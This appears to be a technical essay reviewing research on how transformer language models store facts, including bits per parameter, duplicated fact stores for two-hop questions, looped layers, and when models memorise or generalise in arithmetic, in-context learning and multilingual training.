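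*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 2 bits with the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured, and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. The choice of figure doesn't change the ratios between the three mechanisms, but it matters when inferring from a model's size which mechanism it has learned.

### Why one copy of the facts may not be enough

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens and computes activations for every token at every layer. Attention lets a layer use information from earlier tokens, but only from the layer below. Within one pass, information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not back down.

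Suppose a model stores its facts about people in layers 3 to 5 and is asked for "Bob's mother's boss". When it reads "Bob's mother", those layers look up the answer, Alice. The fact about Alice's boss is also in layers 3 to 5, but "Alice" only becomes available at the end of layer 5. Attention can then carry "Alice" to the word "boss", where it arrives in layer 6, past the layers that store the fact. To answer in the same pass, the model needs a second copy of the fact about Alice's boss in a later layer.

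Johnston and colleagues write the lookup of Bob's mother's boss as *f*₂(*f*₁(Bob, mother), boss), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ contain the same facts in different layers. They point out that a transformer could learn other algorithms that also fit its one-way design. Duplication is therefore a hypothesis about what training produces that needs testing.

Transformers get other kinds of reuse automatically. They apply the same weights at every token position, so one store of facts can handle a thousand people mentioned on a page in the same pass, wherever their names appear. The same first-hop lookup also works for all 17 relations that might follow it. The restriction applies only when a mechanism has to work on its own output.

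The space needed for extra copies of a mechanism depends on its size. The digit-by-digit adder is small, so a network could presumably fit a copy every few layers. A store of millions of facts may take up most of the network, so a second copy would need a lot more space.

### Counting the bits in trained models

To test the hypothesis, Johnston and colleagues generated between 1,000 and 250,000 profiles of fictional people. Each person had 17 relations to other people, chosen at random and independently, so that someone's "child" need not have that person as a "parent". Each also had a birth city, a birth date, an employer and a university. These four attributes could be the final answer to a question but not an intermediate step.

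The models used the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and had between 250,000 and 15 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Most had four layers. In the two-hop experiments, the training data had ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question (a question about a single fact), and every fact appeared as a one-hop question. Training continued until the error had almost stopped falling, usually after about 160 billion tokens.

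Models trained on one-hop questions alone stored about 1.6 bits per parameter, somewhat below Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Earlier runs with four relations and a different training setup stored closer to 2 bits.

Two-hop answers are harder to convert into bits, because the amount a model has stored depends on how it produces them. Johnston and colleagues did the conversion separately for each mechanism and checked which one gave a plausible capacity. In the example with 10,000 people, suppose a model with 2.3 million parameters answers every question correctly. A lookup table would require it to store 17 bits per parameter, far more than anyone has measured. One function would require only 1 bit per parameter, leaving much of the model's capacity unused, and two copies of the function would require 2 bits per parameter.

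The trained models matched the two-copy prediction far better than either alternative. Models that were very small for their dataset did little better than guessing. In larger ones, the stored information rose to almost 2 bits per parameter, then levelled off as the models came close to storing the whole dataset.

On its own, this would be fairly weak evidence. The calculation tests the mechanism and the capacity of 2 bits together. One function and two copies differ only by a factor of two, and the measured capacity for simple facts varied between 1.6 and about 2 bits across set-ups. Twelve-layer models showed a similar but less consistent pattern, perhaps because Johnston and colleagues had tuned the training settings for four-layer models.

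A second test didn't depend on the capacity figure. The three mechanisms should differ in which new questions they can answer.

| Mechanism | New question, but training used both facts in the same hops of other questions | New question using a fact that training showed only in one-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Fails | Fails |
| Two copies | Succeeds | Fails |
| One function | Succeeds | Succeeds |

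Johnston and colleagues tested these predictions by leaving gaps in the training data. For example, they removed every two-hop question whose first hop was "mother", such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", but kept "Who is Bob's mother?" They did the same for particular people, for final attributes and for pairs such as Alice and "boss". They also removed individual two-hop questions while keeping others that used each of the two facts in the same hop.

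Without written reasoning, the models could answer new complete questions but failed on every other kind of gap, as we would expect if they stored two copies of the facts. Learning a fact from one-hop questions did not make it available for either hop of a two-hop question.

The models also seem to have memorised some two-hop answers directly. In most cases, larger models had a wider gap between their error on training questions and their error on new ones. Johnston and colleagues treat this as weak support for a mixture of the two strategies.

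### Small models trapped in memorising

In one experiment by Johnston and colleagues, a shortage of parameters seems to have pushed a model away from the most compact mechanism, although one might expect the opposite.

They gave each person 4 relations instead of 17 and again trained on ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. With 17 relations, there are 17 times as many possible two-hop questions as one-hop questions, so a given two-hop question comes up about 0.6 times as often as a given one-hop question. With 4 relations, there are only 4 times as many, so it comes up 2.5 times as often. Memorising a two-hop answer then reduces the average error more than learning a single fact does.

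The small models memorised two-hop answers and learned little about the single facts. They failed on every kind of new question, and they stored about as much information as a lookup table would.

They could have done much better. For 10,000 people and 4 relations, leaving out the other attributes, the table takes about 2.1 million bits and two copies take about 1.1 million. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 530,000 parameters could store only half the table, but it has room for both copies, which would be enough to answer every question.

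Johnston and colleagues think these models get stuck because they have already filled their capacity. To learn the single facts, a model would have to lose some memorised answers, and its error would rise before the facts became useful for two-hop questions. Training makes small changes that reduce the error, so it doesn't get past this rise. A larger model could build the better mechanism while keeping its memorised answers.

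The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Reducing the number of relations from 17 to 4 made two-hop questions more frequent but also cut the advantage of two copies over a table from 8.5-fold to 2-fold, and either change could have contributed to the result. The experiment does show that training can fail to produce a mechanism that would fit in the available parameters and work better.

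### Probes that found no difference

If a model answers in two steps, its activations should contain the intermediate person at some point. Johnston and colleagues credit Boshi Wang and colleagues with finding this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), where they could read the answer to the first hop from the middle layers. The two-copy account comes from the same paper, which also found that transformers failed on a two-hop question if both of its facts had appeared only in one-hop questions.

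Johnston and colleagues' own models gave no such signal. They trained linear probes to predict the start of the intermediate person's name from the activations at each layer. A predictor with no information would have a loss of 6.47. With 890,320 parameters, the best probe reached 4.64 on a model that had memorised its answers and 5.46 on one that appeared to use two copies, so the intermediate person was, if anything, easier to find in the model that didn't need it. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second model was also much worse at the questions.)

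The largest model, with 13.6 million parameters, answered well and appeared to use two copies. In this model, the best probe for the intermediate person reached 3.67, but a probe for any other relation of the first person did almost as well, at 3.76. For a question about Bob's mother's boss, the probes could apparently identify Bob's neighbour or teacher about as well as his mother, which suggests they were detecting general information about Bob.

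This probe failed to find a mechanism that the held-out tests support, so an unsuccessful probe can mislead just as a successful one can. It may have failed because the first copy can pass on its result in any code that the second copy has learned to decode. If that code is arbitrary, like the four-neuron code for coloured shapes, a linear probe may not be able to pick out all the people whose names start the same way.

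### Why the higher layers lack the facts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, had more success looking inside the model. They adapted Wang and colleagues' data design and trained an eight-layer transformer on 2,000 made-up entities, each with 20 relations to others. The training data included all 40,000 single facts. They built about 274,000 two-hop training questions from a random 95% of the facts, leaving the other 5% out of these questions.

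The model first memorised the training questions. Much later it began to answer new questions made from the 95%, and eventually reached perfect accuracy on them. Later still, it improved on questions whose first hop was one of the reserved facts. It never learned to use a reserved fact in the second hop, however long training went on.

In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, facts known only from one-hop questions failed in both hops, so the two results disagree about the first hop. Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests why the first hop can work. The lower layers look up "Bob's mother" in the same way whether the question ends there or continues, so one store can handle both one-hop questions and first hops. To check this, they inserted the activations that represented an entity after one fact into a two-hop question that reached the same entity by another route. Early in training, this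 swap usually ruined the answer. Later, the model still answered correctly, and the swap worked more often for reserved facts as the model got better at using them in the first hop.

Their model also had far more room than it needed to store every two-hop answer separately. If its layers follow GPT-2's usual proportions, they have roughly 57 million weights, which could store about 113 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The single facts contain about 0.44 million bits, and a table of all 800,000 possible two-hop answers would take about 9 million. So a shortage of space can't be why the model began to compose facts.

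According to Zhang and colleagues, the second hop fails because training on single facts trains the higher layers only to output answers that the lower layers have already found. On one-hop questions, the model has the answer by the fifth layer, and a linear map could imitate the remaining layers almost perfectly. The map did much worse at the fifth layer on two-hop questions, where the remaining layers still had to combine an entity with a relation. Training on "Who is Alice's boss?" therefore stores the fact in the lower layers and doesn't push the higher ones to store it too.

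Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the higher layers further on the reserved facts. They used internal activations as inputs instead of words, and included no two-hop questions. This in effect added the missing facts to the second copy, and the model got much better at using them in the second hop.

Results from larger models fit this picture, though less directly. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned (further trained) models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, they failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The models probably saw the real facts in many contexts during their original training, including as the second step of an inference, so their higher layers may already have a copy.

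In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, as we would expect if each hop needed its own layers. The amount of training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the researchers could reduce that growth but not eliminate it. So even when several copies would take far less space than a table, a model may need an enormous number of examples to learn to use them.

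### Sending the answer back to the start

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, removes the need for a second copy. If the model writes "Bob's mother is Alice", the name "Alice" becomes part of the text and enters the network again at the bottom layer. The model can then use the facts in layers 3 to 5 for the second hop.

The bit counts agree, since the models that Johnston and colleagues trained to write the intermediate step did better than they could have at their size by storing two copies, and came close to the figure for one function. But the tests with gaps in the training data indicate that storing a fact once isn't enough to make it usable everywhere. The models always succeeded when the missing piece was a pairing of the intermediate person with the final attribute, and never when it was the first person. Other gaps gave different results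 in different runs. Johnston and colleagues suspect that a model also learns which names tend to appear in which positions, and that this sometimes overrides the facts.

They also suggest that reuse through writing might help explain why very small models trained to reason in text do so well on mathematics benchmarks. They add that it isn't clear whether models without written reasoning run out of capacity on such problems.

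Looping does something similar without text. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same block of layers more than once, using the block's output as its next input. Zhang and colleagues built one by making the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four, so the facts learned in the lower half of the network were also stored in the upper half.

This largely fixed the problem with the second hop. As before, reserved facts are those that appeared in training only on their own. The accuracies below are for looped models with two architectures, tested on invented data and on natural-language questions built from Wikidata.

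| Looped model and data | No reserved facts | Reserved fact in first hop | Reserved fact in second hop | Reserved facts in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Llama-style, invented | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The original model stayed near chance in the last two columns, so the improvement is large, though far from complete for the Llama-style models. These looped models come close to the results predicted for one function, which neither a lookup table nor two copies of the function can match. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure bits per parameter, so the saving in storage is an inference from how the models generalise.

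Sharing weights also changed how the model represented its intermediate result. For the lower layers to use "Alice" a second time, its representation must be roughly the same as when the name appears in the text. Zhang and colleagues compared the two representations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

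A loop saves weights, but each pass through the block takes as much computation as the first. A lookup also has to finish within one pass. Zhang and colleagues tested only a single repeat.

The method in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) returns a result to the start in another way, by feeding intermediate states back into the model during its reasoning. On two sets of two-hop questions, it was about as accurate as chain of thought and faster. It beat the other methods without chain of thought by more than 20% on the set whose facts all appeared in the fine-tuning data, and by more than 7% on the other set.

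### Two-hop answers in large models

Besides storing facts twice, a model must learn to chain lookups to answer a two-hop question, and ordinary training text may not teach this well. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that produced the 2-bit figure, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested this with questions whose facts were all in the prompt. The prompt listed three people's birth years, followed by three other people, each described as born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group.

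Allen-Zhu trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text. None reliably beat random guessing, which gives the right year a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

The prompt supplied the facts, so the models didn't have to store them. They only had to perform one retrieval after another, and the machinery for that is small enough to repeat in several layers. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models duplicate stored knowledge. It applies to models straight from their initial training, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of this kind of reasoning to the data early on.

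Current frontier models can do much more, at least with well-known facts. In September 2026 Rohan Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, telling both to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 answers from each model.

In one group of questions, the answer was the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one Belgrade's airport is named after. The simplest version named Belgrade, while longer versions replaced the name with a description from which the model first had to identify the city.

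| Starting point of the question | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river flowing through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 samples per question and no error bars. A model might also have learned a direct association that lets it skip a step, although Subramani wrote many of the questions himself and thinks this unlikely for most of them. Still, the steady drop in accuracy as the chain gets longer suggests a limit on how many steps the model can take internally.

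Astra may owe some of its advantage to looping. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* that part of the model consists of looped layers, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited their extent. OpenAI had not published the details. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* relays the original news report's claim that the design resembles a published method for repeating a block of layers.

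Subramani thinks looping is a likely explanation because it would give the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, and would let it carry back far more information than a single written word can hold. Zhang and colleagues found the same advantage in their small models. Looping would also explain how Astra could manage so many more hops when, by Subramani's account, its computation is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's.

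OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more capable model, but Subramani doesn't think this is enough to explain it. However, a model can make more hops without a loop. Sebastian Raschka points out that making an ordinary model larger also lets it do more of its work internally before it writes anything. A larger model could hold more copies of commonly used facts, and more varied training could put those facts where later hops can use them.

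Questions about Belgrade and the Danube can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often Astra's training text used those facts together. A clearer test would be to fine-tune the model on invented facts, with each fact appearing only on its own. If the model could then combine two of them without writing out intermediate steps, it would be doing what the standard transformers in these experiments could not.

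## Do smaller models learn rules where larger ones memorise?

In the two-hop example, a model with room for 5 million bits could hold a single store of facts but not the full table of answers, so we might expect it to learn the store. More generally, suppose a table for some task takes *T* bits, a rule takes *R* bits and the model can hold *C* bits. The capacity-pressure hypothesis is that the model will learn the rule when *R* < *C* < *T*. When *C* is larger than *T*, either fits, so limited capacity no longer favours the rule. If this is right, making a model larger could make it worse on inputs it has never seen.

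The argument assumes that there is a rule to find, but often there isn't one. For example, nothing about a country's name determines its capital. The rule must also take less space than the table in the architecture being used, and a rule that is short to write down may not. A standard transformer, for instance, saves no space by storing two copies of the facts when there are only two relations.

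Gradient descent also has to be able to reach the rule. The small models that Johnston and colleagues trained on four relations had room for a better mechanism but got stuck memorising two-hop answers. There must also be no easier way to lower the error. A model that can't store 100 answers can store the 60 most common ones and get the rest wrong. If each extra answer lowers the error a little and half a rule doesn't lower it at all, training will probably keep adding answers until the model is full.

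### Four held-out problems

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained transformers of four sizes on single-digit addition and subtraction, written out one character at a time. They left out four of the 200 possible problems: 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. Three of the models had a single layer, with widths of 14, 28 and 56. The largest had six layers and a width of 384. They also trained each design to recall 50 capital cities, and then on both tasks together.

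| Parameters (arithmetic version) | Held-out problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, capitals only | Addition, both tasks | Capitals, both tasks | Held-out problems, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 31.2% | 2.0% | 0 of 40 |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 95.0% | 87.6% | 0 of 40 |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0 of 40 |

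Each model had ten attempts at each held-out problem. The model that scored 98% on addition got everything right except 5 + 7 and 7 + 5.

The results from training on one task at a time appear to match the hypothesis. The smallest model couldn't memorise the capitals but solved the missing sums, while the larger models memorised everything but solved none of the missing sums. However, the smallest model may have had room to memorise the arithmetic too. There are 19 possible sums and 19 possible differences, so each answer carries at most 4.2 bits and the 196 training answers carry at most 833 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, 1,460 parameters could hold 2,920 bits, more than three times what the table needs. The 2-bit figure comes from far larger models, and a model this small may store much less (it recalled only a twelfth of the capitals), but the experiment doesn't establish that *C* was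 below *T*.

The smallest model didn't learn addition in general either. On problems with operands up to 19, excluding those with two single-digit operands, it scored 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. The test was harsh because no training problem had a two-digit operand, so nothing in the data showed what the 1 in 15 means. Barron and White call the result narrow extrapolation within the training domain. Learning that answers rise by one from each problem to the next may be enough to get 5 + 7 right.

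The result of training on both tasks is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A second task gives the model more information to store, which should favour learning a rule. The 28-wide model did run short of capacity, and lost an eighth of the capitals and a few sums it otherwise got right. The arithmetic rule fits in 1,460 parameters, since the smallest model had learned it, and using it might have freed room for capitals. Instead the model got more answers wrong, which is easier than learning a rule and is the outcome the hypothesis has to rule out.

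The experiment's design limits what we can conclude in either direction. The held-out set is tiny, and the 40 correct attempts are repeated samples from one trained model, so they aren't independent. Barron and White also report each model's best checkpoint, chosen using an evaluation that includes the held-out problems. This makes the smallest model look better, since it reached a perfect score at several points during training, but it can't explain why the others never did.

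The training settings also differed. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was a thousand times lower for the largest model than for the rest. Training that model for 1.5 million steps, fifty times the usual length, didn't help, but that run used an even lower rate. The three single-layer models shared all their settings, so the contrast between 1,460 and 5,260 parameters is the cleanest evidence. The contrast remained when the regularisation (penalties and random disruption that discourage overfitting) was changed. According to Barron and White, each step covered about half the arithmetic data, so the usual 30,000 steps went through it some 15,000 times, conditions that strongly favour memorising.

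### When the data outgrow the model

Morris and colleagues tested much larger datasets, including real text, and measured memorisation by compression. A model that gives a passage a probability of 1/2^*b* can encode it in *b* bits. They compared each trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language, and counted only the bits that the trained model saved beyond it:

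unintended memorisation = log₂ [ max(*p*_trained, *p*_reference) / *p*_reference ]

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits. If the trained model needs 210, it has memorised none.

Morris and colleagues got their figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits. As they added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits added no capacity.

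They then replaced the random strings with passages of web text. Error on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the data exceeded it, at around 100,000 passages. This pattern is called double descent. The turning point depended on the number of parameters, which suggests that capacity matters as well as the amount of text. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage. Models trained on large datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen.

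The hypothesis would explain this, because a model that can't store passages separately has to share information between them. Morris and colleagues offer it only as "one theory", and the experiment doesn't rule out others. More text also gives better evidence of general patterns, which would help a model of any size. The fall in measured memorisation is harder to interpret, because one of their reference models was larger than the model under test. As the dataset grows, the smaller model falls behind the reference, so its measured memorisation falls whatever is happening inside it. Better predictions on new text are better evidence of generalisation, but they could come from word statistics rather than an algorithm.

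In the random-string experiments, training ran for a million steps of 2,048 strings each, so a model trained on each string in a dataset of 100,000 about 20,000 times. Large language models often train on most of their text only about once. In a single pass, storing a passage word for word can't lower the training error, because the passage doesn't appear again. Memorising helps only with content that recurs in different passages, such as quotations, well-known facts and common sums.

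Single-pass training also removes Barron and White's contrast between a model that can hold all its training data and one that can't. Morris and colleagues estimate that current models are trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, both large and small models can store at most 0.036 bits per token.

Whether a model can store a table of answers depends on the task. The sum 7 + 5 appears on countless web pages, and a model of any useful size can store the answer. But no model can store the sum of every pair of eight-digit numbers, because there are about 8 quadrillion pairs. A larger model could store more of the common cases, but it would still need a rule for the rest, as a smaller one does.

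### Changing the number of tasks

Experiments on in-context learning offer a more controlled way to vary the size of the table. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied it with simple numerical tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The prompt paired example inputs *x* with outputs *w* · *x* plus some noise, and the model had to predict the output for a new *x*.

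Training drew on a fixed set of *M* such lists. A model could store all *M* and average their predictions, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. Or it could compute *w* from the examples by ridge regression, a standard formula for fitting noisy data, which also works for lists outside the training set. Storing the lists gives a lower training error, because the right *w* is always among them.

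With 64 tasks or fewer, the transformers behaved as if they had stored the lists. More training on the same tasks brought the model closer to the stored lists when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though the stored lists would have given a lower training error.

A smaller transformer, with half the layers and half the width, switched between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. If both models follow GPT-2's usual proportions, the larger has eight times as many weights, and its threshold is also eight times as high. A storage limit would produce this match, and making the small model wider or deeper also raised its threshold. But widening the larger model made no difference. Raventós and colleagues suggest that it was already big enough for capacity not to matter, in which case something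 else must set its threshold.

The transformer had learned something closer to the real formula than an imprecise memory of its tasks. A blurred version of the stored lists does cope better with new tasks than the exact lists, but the transformer outperformed the best blurred version the researchers could construct. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold without removing any parameters, though it also made the predictions worse.

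The threshold appears in other set-ups. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found it when the training tasks shared structure, and its position didn't depend on which tasks were used for testing. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) found separate phases of memorising and generalising in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically.

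### A race between two mechanisms

A threshold in the number of tasks could come from learning speed rather than limited storage capacity. A bigger lookup table takes longer to learn, which gives a general mechanism more time to form first. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) set out to test this against the capacity explanation.

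In one experiment, a one-layer transformer received a sequence of 100 random items, each with one of two labels, and then had to supply the label of an item repeated from that sequence. It could memorise the label of every item in the training set, or find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label. It memorised when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items and learned to copy when it had far more.

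Capacity can't explain that figure. Ten thousand binary labels carry 10,000 bits, and the part of the network that memorises has hundreds of thousands of weights. When Nguyen and Reddy trained that part on its own, it was on course to memorise sets of up to 50,000 items, the largest they tried.

In their account, the two mechanisms learn almost independently but from the same error, so whichever succeeds first removes most of the signal that would have trained the other. The network learns to copy if copying forms before the table is complete. The time to memorise *K* items grew roughly as *K*^0.7, and the time to learn copying grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, *N*. The threshold value of *K* should therefore grow as *N*^(1/0.7), or about *N*^1.43, and they measured an exponent of 1.41. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random starting weights either learned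 to copy fairly soon or never did, as you'd expect if the outcome depends on which mechanism succeeds first.

Capacity can still matter in Nguyen and Reddy's theory. If a network lacks the capacity to finish its table, some error always remains, and copying eventually forms, however slowly. They say this could happen in other networks but not in theirs.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports signs of both effects in one model. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from *K* ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The model could predict the next state by identifying which stored chain had produced the sequence and using that chain's probabilities. Or it could count what had followed each earlier occurrence of the current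 state, which works for any chain.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorised them without ever learning to count transitions. With more, it learned to count first but later gradually switched to memorising. The switch took longer with more chains, and extrapolation suggests it would never happen above roughly 7,000. An estimate based on the share of chains the model memorised gave a similar threshold.

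Gibson and colleagues tested what set the threshold of 94 by slowing the learning of the counting mechanism without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose tenfold. Learning speed must therefore play a large part in setting the threshold. They attribute the limit near 7,000 to the difficulty of encoding and retrieving that many chains.

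A rough count supports this. With the usual proportions, a transformer of this width and depth has about 100,000 weights, which could hold some 350,000 bits. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so with 7,000 chains there is about half a bit per probability. With 94 chains there are over 40 bits per probability, far more than any table would need.

If these results carry over, speed determines whether a general mechanism forms at all, and capacity determines whether it survives very long training. Barron and White's 28-wide model may have gone through something similar. It got a couple of the held-out additions right early in training, but none after 5,000 steps.

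### Why wider models memorise more

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the same switch as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. (Gautam Reddy is also an author of this paper, so the accounts are not entirely independent.) They trained transformers on three kinds of task, the simplest of which was predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. A model can do this either by recognising the urn as one of the *D* urns from training or by tallying the colours drawn so far.

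Their formula for the odds of memorising against generalising is

log odds = *γN*^(1−*α*) · Δ*L* − log 2 · (*K*ₘ^*β* − *K*_g^*β*)

Here *N* is the amount of training and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising approach's error is on the training tasks. *K*ₘ and *K*_g are the lengths of the shortest programs for the memorising and generalising approaches, estimated by compressing the code and data for each. The memorising program has to list every urn, so *K*ₘ grows with *D*. Early in training, the second term, which depends on program length, is larger and the simpler approach is favoured. The first term grows with more training and may overtake it.

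The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* come from fitting the formula to the behaviour of trained models. With only these three constants fitted for each kind of task, the formula's odds had correlations of 0.98 or more with how close a model was to either approach.

Wurgaft and colleagues then widened the blocks of neurons between the attention steps. The wider models still memorised at numbers of tasks where narrower ones generalised. In the formula, this appears as a smaller *β*, which fell exponentially with width. This supports the direction of the capacity-pressure hypothesis but not its original sharp form, in which the table stops fitting at some point. The penalty for a long description weakens gradually as the network grows.

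However, *β* is fitted to behaviour and does not measure storage. A wider network may also memorise faster, and the race would then explain the result equally well. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a program's length reflects how hard it is for a transformer to implement, and they call this assumption a crucial limitation of their analysis.

They also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. In the urn task, models trained on many urns still moved slowly towards memorising, and the formula predicts that the time they take to switch grows faster than *D*. A threshold measured after a fixed amount of training would then partly depend on how long that training lasted. Raventós and colleagues found that training their small models four times as long did not change the threshold, but they used regression, so the difference in task may explain the disagreement.

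### Where larger models generalise better

A network also needs capacity to represent a rule. To match ridge regression on tasks with 32 hidden numbers instead of eight, Raventós and colleagues switched to a larger transformer that could express the calculation. Barron and White had to increase their network's width to 14 before it learned arithmetic at all. Below *R*, a larger model can generalise better because it now has enough capacity for the rule.

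Larger models also did better when the rule already fitted, as in Johnston and colleagues' experiment with four relations. Zhang and colleagues' model learned to combine facts even though it had ample room for a table. For web text, Morris and colleagues used a large model trained on much more data as their standard for predicting new passages.

In practice, a model can both memorise and generalise. Barron and White cite *Memorization Without Overfitting* by Tirumala and colleagues (2022), who found that large language models can memorise substantial portions of their training data without the usual signs of overfitting. They also cite Maltoni and Ferrara (2024), who trained a model from the same nanoGPT family on binary arithmetic and found that it generalised to 7-bit addition and multiplication. The training data and how it presents the task may therefore matter as much as model size.

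The two sets of results differ partly in whether the model runs out of training error to reduce. A model that has memorised 196 sums has almost no error left on them, and so almost no training signal from which to learn a rule. A language model that sees each passage about once never reaches that point. Nguyen and Reddy point out that when a few items are very common and most are rare, as words are in natural text, the rare ones keep the error up and give a general mechanism time to form. A larger model trained on such data can store more of the common cases and still have the capacity and training signal to learn a rule for the others.

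## Do languages share machinery because parameters are scarce?

Text in several languages can test the capacity explanation in models trained on ordinary data. Paris is the capital of France in every language, so a model can store that fact separately for each language, or store it once in a shared form and use separate stages to read and write each language.

Suppose a model has to learn a million facts of 20 bits each, and each language has 50,000 words. Storing the facts separately for each language takes 20 million bits per language. A shared store takes 20 million bits in total, plus a dictionary for each language that links its words to shared concepts. Picking out one of 50,000 concepts takes 15.6 bits for each word, so a dictionary takes about 0.8 million bits.

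| Languages | Separate stores (million bits) | Shared store and dictionaries (million bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 40 | 21.6 |
| 10 | 200 | 27.8 |
| 104 | 2,080 | 101 |

The table somewhat overstates the advantage of sharing, because words in different languages rarely match one to one and each language has its own grammar. But linking a word takes 15.6 bits and gives access to 400 bits of facts about it, so sharing would still save space even if each link took many more bits.

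If scarcity is what makes models share, then larger models trained on a fixed body of text should share less.

### The New Testament in English and Fake-English

The capacity explanation comes from work on BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. The multilingual version was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, without labels showing which sentences were translations of each other. Yet after fine-tuning on a task in English, it could often do the task in other languages. In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020), Dufter and Schütze proposed that this happens because BERT has too few parameters to model each language separately.

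They tested the idea on a simplified English New Testament of 17,000 sentences. They made a second language, Fake-English, by adding 2,048 to every token's number in the same text, so the two languages had identical grammar and no words in common. They checked whether the nearest match to an English word or sentence, judged by the model's activations, was its Fake-English counterpart. The score averages word and sentence matching at the input and at layer 8.

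They trained a small network with a width of 64 and a full-sized one with a width of 768. They also removed things the two languages shared, such as position embeddings (the vectors that encode each word's position in the sentence).

| Set-up | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position embeddings for each language | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Also separate special tokens, and no random words from the other language | 0.12 | 0.00 |

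In the standard set-up, the effect of size is modest and uneven. The large network was worse at matching words than the small one, but at layer 8 both found the right sentence 97% of the time. The large network still shared a good deal between languages, although it had nearly twenty times the space it needed. Its layers contain roughly 85 million weights, which could hold 170 million bits at 2 bits each. The text has 228,000 words, so at a generous 20 bits per word, both versions together take only about 9 million bits.

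The results with separate position embeddings are better evidence that scarcity causes sharing, because the small network kept some of its sharing and the large one lost almost all of it. But the large network was also trained with a learning rate twenty times lower, so size wasn't the only difference.

Sharing appeared late in training. In the small network it rose while predictions on new text were still improving, and in the large one it rose mostly after overfitting had begun. Dufter and Schütze take this to mean that the small network had to start using its parameters efficiently sooner. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the large network, which was never short of parameters, started sharing at all.

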